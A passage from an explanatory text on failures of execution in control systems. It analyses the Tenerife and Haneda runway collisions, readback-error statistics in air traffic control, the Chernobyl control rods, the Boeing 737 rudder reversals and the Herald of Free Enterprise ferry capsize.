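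The Dutch argument about the start of the take-off is convincing. If the captain had known that he had no permission, he would have been taking an enormous risk to save perhaps a minute, and nothing on the recorder suggests that he thought he was taking such a risk. He did take off without clearance, but that fact does not explain why he did so. The second Spanish finding, that he disobeyed the order to stand by, rests on the assumption that he heard and understood it.

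The Spanish case is stronger about the seconds that followed. Nobody had reported that Pan Am was off the runway. Two messages indicating that it was still there came after the noise had stopped, and a colleague asked the captain directly whether it was clear. A misunderstanding about permission to take off does not explain why he answered with an emphatic yes, when a short radio call would have settled the question. He had also started about six seconds early, while the copilot was still reading back the clearance. A readback allows the tower to correct a mistake, and by moving before it ended he gave the tower no chance to do so in time. The Dutch department nevertheless did not consider this a serious operational error.

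### How far it was a failure of execution

In the control loop, the tower is the controller, the radio link is the control path, and the movement of aircraft on the runway is the controlled process. The KLM captain is both the tower's actuator and a lower-level controller, one that receives orders from above and decides how to carry them out.

The order to stand by comes closest to a textbook case of inadequate execution, because the controller sent it but it did not reach the KLM cockpit intact. It also seems to pass the membership test. The order was appropriate given what the controller knew, although its wording suited a stationary aircraft, and the right order for an aircraft already rolling was to stop. If the order had taken effect, the constraint would probably have held. Three seconds before the order began, the KLM aircraft's airspeed was only about 46 knots, and the Pan Am wreckage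 lay about 1,385 metres from the end of the runway where KLM had started. A crew that clearly heard it had no permission to take off would have had room to stop.

The route clearance is harder to classify. It was correct, and the copilot's readback confirms that every important word got through, but its meaning changed, which Leveson also counts as a communication flaw. It matters, though, whether the fault lay in the words or in the listener. The best evidence of ambiguous language is the investigators' first hearing of the tape, and it concerns the phrase that the KLM copilot sent to the tower, which was feedback. Nobody ran a similar trial on the tower's message to see how many pilots would take it as permission to take off. The evidence that wording misled the controller is therefore much better than the evidence that it misled the captain.

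Under a standing rule, a crew does not take off until the tower clears it. The captain broke this rule about nine seconds before the tower began its order to stand by. The radio noise during that order therefore cannot have caused his mistake, though it removed the best chance of correcting it.

At the tower's level of the control structure, these events were inadequate execution, because the controller's decisions about KLM were sound and the aircraft did not follow them. They also involved a wrong control action at the cockpit's level, since the captain ordered take-off power based on a false model of the runway, and his brakes and engines worked as commanded. Both descriptions are correct, and the Spanish and Dutch investigators were largely arguing about which level to describe.

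The two descriptions lead to different remedies, and the three Spanish recommendations draw on both. One was to comply exactly with instructions and clearances. Another was to use standard, concise and unequivocal language. The third was to keep the word "take-off" out of the route clearance and leave enough time between the route clearance and the take-off clearance. None of them dealt with two stations transmitting at once. Changes to phraseology and readback followed.

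## Reading instructions back: what it catches and what it misses

The KLM copilot at Tenerife read back the route clearance correctly, but the aircraft was already moving by then. Reading instructions back is still aviation's main protection against a garbled order. Hospitals use it too, for test results phoned to a ward and for orders called out while a team treats an injured patient. In American air traffic control, researchers have used recordings to count how many readback errors pilots made and how many the controllers caught.

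### Send, repeat, check

In closed-loop communication, the sender gives an instruction, the receiver repeats it (the readback), and the sender listens and corrects any errors (the hearback).

Suppose a controller tells a crew to descend to "one two thousand" feet. If noise covers part of the message, the pilot can notice the gap and ask for a repeat. But if the pilot hears "two thousand", nothing sounds wrong in the cockpit, and the controller can hear the mistake only when the pilot reads the altitude back. If the pilot gives a call sign, the controller can also tell when the wrong aircraft has answered. If no readback comes, the controller knows the message may not have arrived.

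A readback catches a mistake only if somebody hears it. In *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, Cardosi (1993) describes a real case in which a pilot cleared to 12,000 feet read back 2,000. The controller's next transmission gave the local altimeter setting and did not mention the altitude. A controller who is satisfied with a readback often says nothing more about it, so the pilot cannot tell whether the controller has checked it or ignored it.

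The hearback also gives controllers a last chance to catch their own slips. If a controller means 12,000 feet but says 10,000, the pilot should read back 10,000. To catch the slip, the controller has to compare the readback with the intended altitude, because it will match the spoken one.

Closed-loop communication does not show how the receiver interprets the words or what they do next. In one case on the tapes, a pilot read back a radio frequency correctly and then dialled in a different one.

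### What crews must read back

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, requires crews to read back the safety-related parts of spoken clearances and instructions. Crews must always read back route clearances and any clearance or instruction to enter, cross, land on, take off from or hold short of a runway. The same applies to the runway in use, altimeter settings, transponder codes, altitudes, headings and speeds. Crews may acknowledge other instructions without reading them back if the reply makes clear that they have understood and will comply. The controller must listen to the readback and correct any discrepancy at once.

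ICAO also reserves the word "take-off" for giving or cancelling permission to take off. In any other message, controllers and pilots use a word such as "departure". The Spanish investigators recommended this after Tenerife. Because a route clearance should no longer contain "take-off", a crew that mishears part of it is less likely to mistake it for permission to take off. The readback rule deals with any ambiguity or mishearing that remains.

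### Errors made, caught and left

Early evidence came from incident reports. The Flight Safety Foundation (1995) recounts a 1981 review of 28,000 reports that American pilots and controllers had submitted over five years. More than 70 per cent involved problems in passing on information, mostly by voice. It also describes a list of communication failures drawn up by Monan, who studied similar reports. The list included misheard numbers, inadequate acknowledgements and controllers who did not hear the error in a readback. Such reports help identify what can go wrong, but they cannot show how often it does, because nobody reports the exchanges that go well.

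*An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) measured how often readback errors occur in ordinary traffic. TRACON controllers handle aircraft on their way into and out of airports. A former controller and two pilots reviewed 48 separate hours of tape from eight facilities, half recorded under high workload and half under moderate workload. In 9,409 messages that contained an instruction or other substantive content, they found 81 readback errors, of which the controllers missed 32.

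For every thousand instructions, that comes to:

- errors made: 81 ÷ 9,409 × 1,000 = 8.6
- errors caught: 49 ÷ 9,409 × 1,000 = 5.2
- errors left: 32 ÷ 9,409 × 1,000 = 3.4

Readback and hearback removed about 60 per cent of the errors that could be heard in pilots' replies. Controllers had nothing to check for the 7 per cent of messages that pilots answered with a bare acknowledgement such as "roger" (5 per cent) or not at all (2 per cent). If pilots misheard those messages as often as the ones they read back, about 0.7 more errors per thousand messages went undetected. Pilots only partly read back another 26 per cent of messages, which could have hidden more errors.

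Multiplying the error rate, 8.6 per thousand, by the share missed, 40 per cent, also gives 3.4. For these 48 hours, the result follows from arithmetic alone. Using the same calculation to forecast another airport or another hour assumes independence, meaning that a controller is equally likely to miss an error whatever its kind or cause. The study's own figures contradict this assumption.

| Instruction | Errors per 1,000 readbacks | Errors that controllers missed | Errors left per 1,000 readbacks |
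|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 4 | 3 of 14 | 0.9 |
| Radio frequency | 11 | 5 of 21 | 2.6 |
| Heading | 8.5 | 16 of 29 | 4.7 |
| Speed | 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 |

If controllers missed wrong altitudes at the average rate, 1.6 errors per thousand would go uncaught, nearly twice the actual number. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers catch wrong altitudes and frequencies more easily because they assign the same ones all day. The counts are small, though, so two or three more missed altitudes would have changed the comparison considerably.

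Workload could break the assumption more seriously, because in a rush pilots may mishear more while controllers listen less. For example, half of all instructions might go out in calm periods, with 4 errors per thousand and 20 per cent of them missed, and the other half in rushes, with 13.2 errors per thousand and 60 per cent missed. The averages are again 8.6 errors per thousand and 40 per cent missed, which multiply to 3.4 missed errors per thousand. But the true figure is 4.4, and nine-tenths of the missed errors occur in rushes, when a mistake is likely to be most dangerous.

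### Why controllers miss them

The earlier study by Cardosi covered the centres that control aircraft cruising between airports. Its 47 hours of tape contained 3,576 clearances and 27 readback errors, of which controllers missed three. Per thousand clearances, pilots made 7.6 errors, and controllers caught 6.7 and missed 0.8. The pilots erred almost as often as those near airports, but the controllers missed a quarter as many errors. Three misses are too few to give a precise rate, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

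The pace of work may explain much of this. Controllers near airports issued an instruction about every 18 seconds on average, and those in en route centres about every 47 seconds. Cardosi points out that a controller may already be thinking about the next clearance during a readback, particularly at busy times. Morrow, Lee and Rodvold, whose work she summarises, also studied controllers near airports, using 42 hours of tape from four facilities. They too found errors in fewer than one per cent of readbacks, and controllers corrected only half of those errors.

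Controllers also tend to hear what they expect to hear, and after giving an instruction they expect to hear it repeated. In one exchange, a controller gave a crew an altitude, an altimeter setting and a speed of 200 knots. The pilot read back the wrong altimeter setting and a speed of 300 knots. The controller corrected the altimeter setting, which came last in the readback, but not the speed.

Long messages make errors more likely. Near airports, instructions with four or more pieces of information made up 26 per cent of those read back but accounted for 51 per cent of the errors. In a simulator experiment by Morrow and Rodvold, pilots misread and queried one message containing four commands more often than two messages containing two each. Cardosi advises controllers to put no more than four pieces of information into an unexpected message to a cruising aircraft. However, splitting messages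 adds transmissions, which take up time on a frequency that may already be crowded.

Even a correct readback may come from the wrong aircraft. On the tapes from near airports, a controller told flight 203 to turn and descend, and flight 785 of the same airline accepted the instruction. Pilots gave their full call sign in only 56 per cent of readbacks and no call sign in 13 per cent. In 79 cases the pilot and the controller used different call signs, usually for the same aircraft, and about half of these mismatches went uncorrected.

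Pilots in the same study asked for a full or partial repeat 127 times, more than twice as often as controllers caught a wrong readback (49 times). Asking for a repeat works only when the pilot has a doubt, but it does not depend on the controller listening to a readback. Cardosi warns pilots against reading back a guess in the hope that the controller will catch any error.

### Haneda, 2 January 2024

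A Japan Airlines Airbus A350 landed at Tokyo's Haneda airport after dark and struck a coast guard Dash 8 that had been standing on the runway for about 40 seconds. Five of the six people on the coast guard aircraft died. All 379 people on the Airbus got out before fire destroyed it.

The coast guard crew had correctly read back an instruction to go to a holding point, the place on a taxiway where aircraft wait before entering the runway. The second interim report, the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation* (2025), confirms this and adds that the first officer ran through the checklist crews use after receiving permission to enter the runway. The first interim report, the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024), gives the times and the words spoken.

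| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:44:56 | Tower clears the Airbus to land |
| 17:45:10 | Coast guard crew first calls the tower controller in charge of this runway |
| 17:45:14 | Tower: "Number one, taxi to holding point C5" |
| 17:45:18 | First officer reads this back correctly |
| 17:45:25 | Captain calls for the Before Takeoff Checklist |
| 17:46:13 | Coast guard aircraft passes the holding point |
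| 17:46:20 | Warning appears on the tower's screens |
| 17:46:46 | Coast guard aircraft is lined up on the runway |
| 17:47:27 | Collision |

The controller meant that the coast guard aircraft would be the first to depart after the Airbus landed. At Haneda, "number one" gave an aircraft's place among the departures or among the arrivals, never in a combined order for the runway. Japan's standards for controllers had a set phrase for telling crews their place in the landing order, but none for the take-off order. The controller and the crew both expected the coast guard aircraft to be the next to take off, and their words were consistent with that. They differed over whether another aircraft would land first, but neither the instruction nor the readback revealed this.

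The crew had not heard the tower clear the Airbus to land, because they joined that controller's frequency 14 seconds after the clearance. They were also running late with relief supplies for victims of the previous day's earthquake. The tower sent them to a nearer entrance than the one it gave the aircraft ahead of them, and the captain thought this meant their relief flight had priority. The controller had checked the flight plan and decided that the flight needed no priority, but chose the nearer entrance because it made it easier to fit the aircraft in between two landings.

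The captain later remembered hearing "line up and wait", the phrase that permits an aircraft to enter the runway, and reading it back with the first officer. The recordings contain no such instruction, and no exchange between the tower and the crew after the correct readback. His memory after the crash is weak evidence of what he understood before it, but he was also recorded calling for the checklist within seven seconds of the correct readback, which suggests he thought he could enter the runway. The Japan Transport Safety Board thinks it highly probable that both pilots took the tower's actual instruction as permission to enter.

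The captain provided a second loop inside the cockpit by confirming what the first officer had read back. The captain repeated only "Number one" and "C5", leaving out "holding point", the words that set the limit. About six minutes earlier, at another runway, the tower had told the crew to "hold short", and the captain had repeated that phrase in full. "Hold short of the runway" states the prohibition outright, whereas "taxi to holding point C5" only implies it through the name of a place. The more explicit wording might have prevented the mistake, though one crew's behaviour on one evening is not enough to establish that.

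The correct readback may also have made the controller less watchful. The board lists the readback, and the sight of the aircraft turning towards C5 as instructed, among the likely reasons the controller did not notice the aircraft on the runway. A readback shows which words were received, but the controller also needed to know where the aircraft would stop, and could learn that only by watching it. Two seconds before the aircraft passed the holding point, a colleague called with a request about the spacing of later arrivals, and the controller looked down at a screen to deal with it.

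In December 2025 the board was still working out how much each factor had contributed. It had added several to its list, including the captain's fatigue, the lack of a coast guard rule against unnecessary talk in the cockpit at critical moments, and the possibility that the pilots may not have checked together that no other aircraft was about to land.

For the tower, this was inadequate execution. The order to go to the holding point was appropriate, and the runway would have been clear for the Airbus if the crew had stopped there. The order reached the cockpit intact, unlike the order to stand by at Tenerife.

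### Lights and alarms

Haneda had equipment that might have stopped the aircraft without relying on spoken instructions. Stop bars are rows of red lights across a taxiway, which a controller turns off to let an aircraft through. They were out of service that evening because workers were replacing the control system. The board lists the outage as a possible factor, but even working stop bars would probably have been off. By the board's account of the rules, controllers could use them when visibility was 600 metres or less, or when they expected it to worsen and thought the lights necessary. Visibility that evening was at least 10 kilometres.

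Runway status lights are automatic. Equipment that tracks aircraft turns on red lights at a runway entrance when it is unsafe to enter, so a crew that has misunderstood its clearance is warned even if the tower has noticed nothing. The lights depend on the tracking, however, and pilots learn to doubt a light that often comes on without good reason.

The tower's own alarm had this problem. It used radar and other tracking data to detect when two aircraft were about to occupy the same runway, and it turned the runway yellow on the controllers' screens. The warning began 67 seconds before the collision and stayed on until just after it. The board asked three controllers about the warning, and none of them remembered seeing it. The system often gave warnings when there was no conflict, partly because its designers had built in a margin for errors in measuring position, so the controllers had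 come to disregard it. The alarm made no sound. The tower had no rule on how to respond to a warning and gave no formal training on it.

A sound might have drawn attention to the screen, and the military-run tower at New Chitose airport had used one since 2013. But an alarm with sound can still be false, and without a rule the controller must decide in the last minute before a landing whether to believe it. The Japan Transport Safety Board sees a parallel with a 2001 accident, when controllers also had no rules for handling a warning that two aircraft were too close.

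One controller, at the radar facility, did notice on a display that the coast guard aircraft was on the runway. The controller assumed that the Airbus would break off its landing and asked the tower about it roughly 15 seconds before the collision. The tower controller did not know that the runway was occupied and did not understand the reason for the question, since the Airbus appeared to be approaching normally. "The coast guard aircraft is on the runway" would have been harder to misunderstand, though it would have left little time to act.

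### Text messages and automatic checking

With data link, the controller sends a text message to a cockpit screen, and the crew presses a key to say they will comply. Other transmissions cannot drown out a text, and the crew can reread it. But a key press tells the controller less than a spoken readback does, because a pilot who has misread a number can accept it without repeating it. Crews also no longer overhear instructions to other aircraft, which, as Cardosi and colleagues point out, can help them predict their own. Writing, reading and answering a text takes time, so data link is poorly suited to urgent instructions.

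The figures suggest that data link would be of limited help near airports. Changes of radio frequency are routine and suit text well, and they accounted for 21 of the 81 readback errors there. However, controllers already caught most of those, so moving all frequency changes to text would have removed only 5 of the 32 errors that controllers missed. Headings accounted for half of the 32, but text suits them less well because controllers often need a crew to turn immediately. Text could help more with cruising aircraft, where 11 of the 27 errors concerned frequencies and there is more time.

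With speech recognition, pilots still read instructions back aloud, but a program helps the controller check them. It transcribes the instruction and the reply, compares them and flags any difference. Unlike a controller, it cannot get tired or be distracted by the next clearance. But wrong readbacks are rare. Out of a thousand instructions near airports, pilots read back about 860, about 851 of them correctly. Suppose the program catches all 8.6 errors but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the correct readbacks. It would then raise about 17 alarms, half of them false, and only 3.4 would concern errors that the controller would have missed. The other four alarms in five would be either false or about errors the controller would have caught anyway. Controllers at Haneda had already learned to ignore a system like that.

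A program that compares words would also have missed the coast guard crew's mistake, because their readback was correct. To catch it, the program would have had to compare the instruction with what the aircraft did next.

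## Actuators that did the opposite of the command: Chernobyl and the Boeing 737 rudder

At Haneda, the tower's order reached the cockpit intact, but the crew did something else. A machine can also receive a command and do something else. In April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant pressed the shutdown button and the reactor's power rose. When a Boeing 737 crew near Pittsburgh pushed a rudder pedal in September 1994, the rudder most likely moved in the opposite direction.

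### No response, a weak response and a reversed one

An actuator can do nothing, respond too weakly or slowly, or respond contrary to the command. The water tank from the discussion of delay, whose controller orders a correction of *k* times the error, shows why the differences matter. Leave out the delay, and suppose the pump delivers *a* times what the controller orders. The error *x* then changes at the rate

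*x*′(*t*) = −*a* · *k* · *x*(*t*)

A healthy pump has *a* = 1. If a worn pump has *a* = 0.5, the error shrinks half as fast, and doubling *k* restores the original rate. A dead pump has *a* = 0, so changing *k* has no effect. A pump wired backwards has *a* = −1, and the error grows, doubling every 0.69/*k* seconds. That is about 3.9 seconds with *k* at 0.18 per second and 0.7 seconds with *k* at 1, so a more forceful controller loses control of the tank sooner.

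When a command has too little effect, controllers tend to increase it, as a driver presses the brake pedal harder if the car hardly slows. This is sensible because weak actuators are far more common than reversed ones. But if the actuator is reversed, the command makes the error grow, which looks like a stronger disturbance and seems to require more of the same command. To recover, the controller has to suspect the actuator and withdraw the command, usually within seconds.

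### How the Chernobyl rods added power

A reactor's chain reaction grows when its reactivity is positive and dies away when its reactivity is negative. Control rods lower reactivity by absorbing the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Unit 4 at Chernobyl had 211 rods, most of which entered the core from above. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was up, the graphite kept water out of its channel. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, this gave moving the rod more effect.

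The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published its advisory group's second account of the accident as the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. From its description and annexes, the shutdown went as follows:

1. With a rod fully raised, about 4.5 metres of graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and the same below.
2. On the shutdown command, the rods started down at 0.4 metres per second. Absorber entered the top of the core and slowed the reaction there. At the bottom, graphite pushed out the water and speeded the reaction up. The graphite needed about three seconds to fill the lower gap.
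3. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the middle of the core, so the upper and lower halves were running almost independently. Absorber at the top did little to restrain the bottom.
4. The extra power boiled more of the cooling water. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the boiling raised the power again.

Full insertion took 18 seconds, because each rod fitted its channel closely and had to push through the water in it. Three seconds after the operator pressed the button, alarms showed that the power was rising too fast and was already above 530 megawatts, up from 200. Six seconds after that, a signal indicated that a fuel channel had ruptured. The rods jammed about halfway down.

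Whether the shutdown command added reactivity depended on the reactivity margin, which expresses the absorbing capacity already in the core as a number of fully inserted rods. A Soviet commission, whose report the IAEA reprinted, cites later calculations in which the command strongly reduced reactivity at a margin of about 30 rods. At 15, the permitted minimum, the reduction in the first six seconds was much weaker. At 7, the command added reactivity for the first eight seconds. On the night of the accident the margin was about 6 to 8, because the operators had raised nearly all the rods to offset the xenon.

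### What the operators had been told

Engineers found the effect in 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl Unit 4. The chief design organisation informed the other plants and announced that it would limit the number of rods operators could raise completely. However, the operating rules never included this limit, and the designers did not change the rods. According to the IAEA's group, many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

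The operators had a rule requiring a margin of at least 15 rods, but they thought its purpose was to keep the power even across a very large core. Nuclear Engineering International reports that staff at other plants read the rule the same way. Nobody had told the operators that the margin also determined whether the shutdown button would work. Their control desk did not show the margin, which a computer some 50 metres away took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate. The IAEA's group thinks the operator probably did not know the figure during the critical part of the test.

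### From operators' violations to design

In 1986 Soviet experts told the IAEA that the accident came from an improbable combination of rule violations by the staff, and the advisory group's first report largely accepted this. The experts did not mention the fault in the rods. INSAG-7 moved the emphasis to the design and withdrew several of the charges, such as running the reactor below 700 megawatts, which no rule had forbidden. The staff had also blocked an automatic shutdown meant to follow when both turbines stop. The 1986 report said that this shutdown would have saved the reactor, but INSAG-7 points out that it might well have destroyed the reactor at that moment, since it would have inserted the same rods.

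The group still considered critical actions by the operators "most ill judged". The operators let the margin fall below the minimum, and when they could not reach the planned 700 megawatts, they improvised and ran the test at 200. Rods raised that far would have been slow to start absorbing neutrons even without the graphite fault. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer for operations, replied in Nuclear Engineering International to another criticism, that the cooling water had been too close to boiling. He argued that operators could not avoid this condition, and that if a reactor explodes in unavoidable conditions, the only answer is to prohibit its operation.

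The operators' decisions put the reactor in such a state, but the shutdown command made it worse because of the reactor's design. The staff can fairly be blamed for improvising a test, but hardly for ignoring a danger that the designers knew about and had not explained to them.

The graphite's share of the surge is less certain. Slowing pumps may instead have let the water boil first. The Soviet commission found no rise in power before the button was pressed, which counts against this explanation, but it could not establish why the operator pressed the button. Three Soviet computer models put the surge at anything from 3.5 to about 80 times the initial power, and none reproduced the alarms at three seconds. The IAEA's group concluded that it did not matter which fault came last, since the rod flaw could have destroyed the reactor. The distinction matters a little for the membership test.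 If the rods started the surge, the order to shut down was right and a sound actuator would have prevented the loss, but if boiling started it, even good rods might have been too slow with an insertion time of 18 seconds.

### The rudder that could turn against the pedal

USAir flight 427 was approaching Pittsburgh when it met the wake of another airliner, rolled and dived into the ground, killing all 132 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and concluded in *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999) that the rudder, the hinged panel on the tail that swings the nose left or right, had moved as far as the air pressure on it allowed, most likely in the opposite direction to the pilots' command.

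A 737 pilot normally moves the rudder through a hydraulic system. The pedal moves a small valve, which directs hydraulic fluid to one side or the other of a piston that moves the rudder. The valve has an inner slide that moves within an outer slide, which moves within a housing. The inner slide moves first, and the outer one moves only when the pilot wants the rudder to move faster than the inner slide alone allows. Each slide carries about half the flow.

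If the outer slide jams off centre, it can send fluid that turns the rudder left. When the pilot pushes the right pedal, the inner slide moves the other way, which should cancel the unwanted flow. But the linkage inside the unit can flex, letting the inner slide travel up to 0.018 inches (about half a millimetre) past its normal range. There it opens the wrong passages, and the fluid drives the rudder further left.

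Pushing on the pedal thus produces the reversal, but once the linkage reaches a solid stop, pushing much harder works mechanically against the hydraulics and brings the rudder partway back. According to the NTSB, each extra inch of pedal travel takes about 300 pounds of force. Full rudder normally takes about 70 pounds, and the most a pilot can exert is around 500.

### Testing the accident valve

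The valve from flight 427 survived the crash and passed the manufacturer's acceptance test several times. It also worked normally with air in the fluid and under sudden loads like those from a wake. Investigators fed chips of various materials into similar valves. Almost all the chips sheared, and the one that jammed a slide marked it. The accident valve had no such mark, although the pilots' union, ALPA (2012), points out that some jams of the outer slide leave no mark.

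In 1996 the investigators chilled the accident valve and a new one to −40°C and injected hydraulic fluid at about 77°C. The new valve worked normally, but the accident valve stuck at full left for about five seconds at the end of the fourth command. Its parts fitted more tightly, with as little as 3.3 thousandths of a millimetre between the outer slide and the housing, compared with 4.8 in the new valve. The NTSB did not expect such an extreme temperature difference in normal flight, and the accident valve worked in a milder test that simulated an overheated pump.

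Boeing then observed that a jammed outer slide could make the rudder reverse. NTSB tests in November 1996 confirmed this on three units. Of the three, the accident unit reversed with the outer slide jammed closest to neutral, and the new unit needed the largest offset.

The tests showed that the valve could reverse, but not that it had done so over Pittsburgh. The flight recorder stored only 11 parameters, which did not include rudder position, so investigators had to infer the rudder's movement from simulations. They used the crew's speech and breathing on the cockpit recording as evidence of whether the rudder had reversed or a pilot had pushed and held the left pedal, and concluded that a reversal was more likely.

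Boeing disagreed, arguing that there was no certain proof of a malfunction in flight and that the crew could have applied the left rudder themselves after the wake startled them. On this account, the crew's control action was wrong and the rudder carried it out correctly.

Two other flights support the board's view. The NTSB (1996) concluded that when the captain of Eastwind flight 517 commanded left rudder in June 1996, the rudder moved fully right. The aircraft landed safely, so investigators could question the captain and test an undamaged unit. United flight 585 had crashed at Colorado Springs in 1991, and the board at first found no cause. Fire had damaged its valve too badly for testing, but in 2001 the board attributed that crash to a reversal as well. What would have jammed the slides remains unknown. The board's findings, reproduced in FAA (2022), list tight clearances, temperature,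 particles in the fluid and "other unknown factors" as possible causes. Investigators found no physical trace of a jam, so the evidence supports a reversal only as the "most likely" explanation.

Boeing introduced a redesigned valve in 1998, and the NTSB's report already discusses fractures in the new valve's outer slides. In 2002 the US aviation regulator ordered airlines to fit, within six years, a new rudder control system that replaced the single two-slide valve with separate valves.

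### What testing at the limits can reveal

The operators at Chernobyl expected the button to shut the reactor down, and 737 pilots expected the right pedal to turn the rudder right. These expectations matched everything they had seen and were wrong only in conditions that normal operation hardly ever reached. Long experience therefore made the operators and pilots more confident without testing their expectations in those conditions.

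Tests under extreme conditions can reach the states in which an actuator does the opposite of the command. The start-up tests of 1983 found the Chernobyl fault more than two years before the accident, but the organisations mishandled the result. In the thermal tests of the 737 rudder valves, one valve stuck but a new one did not.

Passing a test is weaker evidence. Air & Space Magazine's *Probable Cause* describes the trials a hydraulic valve had to pass for Boeing, which included five million back-and-forth movements and the same shock of hot fluid in a frozen valve. If a part completes *n* independent cycles without a fault, we can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a fault per cycle is below about 3/*n*, here 0.6 in a million. But this figure holds only for the test conditions, and engineers cannot learn what happens when one slide is stuck from cycles in which both are free.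 The figure also doesn't cover valves with different clearances, and the NTSB reports that only one valve went through qualification testing when regulators first certified the 737. To find the reversal, engineers had to jam the outer slide at different positions and watch which way the rudder moved.

### When redundancy fails

Redundant parts protect against faults that occur independently. If one in a hundred of Chernobyl's 211 control rods had stuck at random, about 209 would still have gone in. Soviet experts told the IAEA that the large number of rods made up for their slowness. But nearly all the rods had the same graphite and the same water gap, so when the operator lowered them together, having more rods made the effect of the fault larger.

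The 737 had two hydraulic systems, either of which could move the rudder alone. The same valve directed both, so in a reversal they pushed the rudder the wrong way together, with nearly 6,000 pounds of force. The second hydraulic system therefore gave no protection against a fault in the valve.

The pilots' other defence was to roll the aircraft back with the control wheel, which moves surfaces on the wings. Below a certain speed, these surfaces cannot overcome a fully deflected rudder, and AVweb's *USAir 427* quotes the union's position that they were insufficient on flight 427. In later flight tests, pilots who responded promptly and with good technique regained control within 500 feet of height. The crews of flights 427 and 585 had not been trained in this technique, because nobody had yet developed the training.

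## The Herald of Free Enterprise, 1987: a safety order that was not carried out

On the British ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, the command had to pass through people, unlike in the Chernobyl rods and the 737 rudder valve, where hardware turned a correct command into the wrong effect. The ferry left Zeebrugge in Belgium on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open, although a written instruction made one officer responsible for making sure they were shut. Mr Justice Sheen led the British formal investigation as Wreck Commissioner. Its 1987 report on Court No. 8074, usually called the Sheen report, confirmed 188 deaths. MAIB's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* gives the number now accepted, 193.

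### How the ferry sailed with its doors open

The Herald was a roll-on/roll-off ferry. Vehicles drove through doors at the bow and stern onto a long open deck not far above the waterline, so the ship could not safely go to sea until the doors were closed.

The assistant bosun, Mark Stanley, was responsible for closing the bow doors. He had opened them on arrival and worked on cleaning and maintenance until the bosun released him. He then fell asleep in his cabin and slept through the loudspeaker call to "harbour stations", which sends the crew to their places for departure. The chief officer, Leslie Sabel, was in charge of loading the main vehicle deck and left it for the bridge while the doors were still open. He told the court that he had seen a man he took to be the assistant bosun coming towards the controls, but the court concluded that his memory was wrong.

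The bosun had been working near the doors and thought he was the last to leave the deck. He put a chain across the opening after the last car came aboard, and could have shut the doors then. He told the court it had never been part of his duties to close them or make sure somebody else was there to do it.

The master, Captain David Lewry, could not see the doors from the bridge and had no indicator light for them, a flaw in feedback. The ferry sailed at 18:05, five minutes late, passed the outer harbour wall at 18:24 and picked up speed. Its bow was still low because the crew had filled ballast tanks to bring it down to Zeebrugge's loading ramp. Water poured through the open doors and ran to one side of the vehicle deck, which had no partitions to stop it. The ship capsized about four minutes after passing the wall.

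### What the orders required and how officers read them

A general instruction of July 1984 required the officer loading the main vehicle deck to ensure that the bow doors were "secure when leaving port". Officers had come to read this as a duty to see that someone was at the controls, ready to close the doors. Under this reading an officer could leave before the doors closed, although he could confirm that they were secure only after they had closed. On 6 March Sabel did not meet even this weaker duty, because nobody was at the controls.

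The court found the instruction unclear but rejected the officers' reading of it. Nobody had enforced the instruction, whatever its precise meaning, and the court held that enforcing it would have prevented the disaster.

The officers had a practical reason for reading the order as they did. The company's guide to bridge procedures required the officer of the watch or the master to be on the bridge about 15 minutes before sailing. If the loading officer was also the officer of the watch, he could not both follow this rule and stay below until the doors shut. A senior master had told the company so in August 1982, explaining that both deck officers were fully occupied with loading at that stage before sailing. The company employed one fewer deck officer on the Zeebrugge route than on the shorter Calais route because the longer crossing gave the officers more time to rest.

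Closing the doors took less than three minutes, so the loading officer could have watched them close if the ship had waited. But the officers felt pressure to leave as soon as loading ended, and often called the crew to harbour stations before loading was complete. In August 1986 the company's operations manager at Zeebrugge wrote to his assistants that he expected ships to leave 15 minutes early. He told them to "put pressure on" a first officer who seemed slow.

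Another standing order allowed the master to sail without a report on the doors. Heads of department had to report any deficiency that might make them unready for sea, and "in the absence of any such report the Master will assume" that the ship was ready. The court would have read this as an order about defective equipment, but masters had come to treat the lack of a report at sailing time as confirmation that everything was ready, including the doors.

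Silence is poor evidence of readiness because it can mean either that nothing is wrong or that the person who should report the problem is absent or unaware of it. On the Herald, the man who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the officer who should have checked them believed they were about to be closed. If the master had needed a report that the doors were closed before sailing, the ship would have stayed at the berth.

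### From the company to the assistant bosun

The order to close the doors changed as it passed down the chain of command. The company's standing orders did not mention opening or closing the doors, so the master had permission to sail unless somebody reported a problem. The chief officer's duty to ensure that the doors were secure became a duty to see that a man was ready to close them, and on the day he merely expected the man to arrive. The order to the assistant bosun, Stanley, was a general call to stations, which he had to hear and understand as an instruction to close the doors, but he did not hear it.

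None of them had to tell the level above that the work was done. Lewry saw Sabel arrive on the bridge but did not ask whether the ship was secure, and Sabel did not report.

### Four reasons an order is not executed

People may fail to carry out an order because they did not receive it, interpreted it differently than intended, lacked the time or staff, or gave priority to a stronger order. All four reasons apply to the Herald, and they need different remedies.

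| Reason | On the Herald | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The order was not received | Stanley slept through the call to harbour stations | Requiring him to report that he was at his post |
| It was reinterpreted | "Secure" became "somebody is ready to close them" | Wording that named the check: stay until the doors are shut, then tell the bridge |
| It could not be done with the time and people given | The loading officer also had to be on the bridge | Another officer, or a later time for reaching the bridge |
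| It gave way to a stronger order | Managers pressed for early departures | A rule that no ship leaves its berth with the doors open, whatever the timetable |

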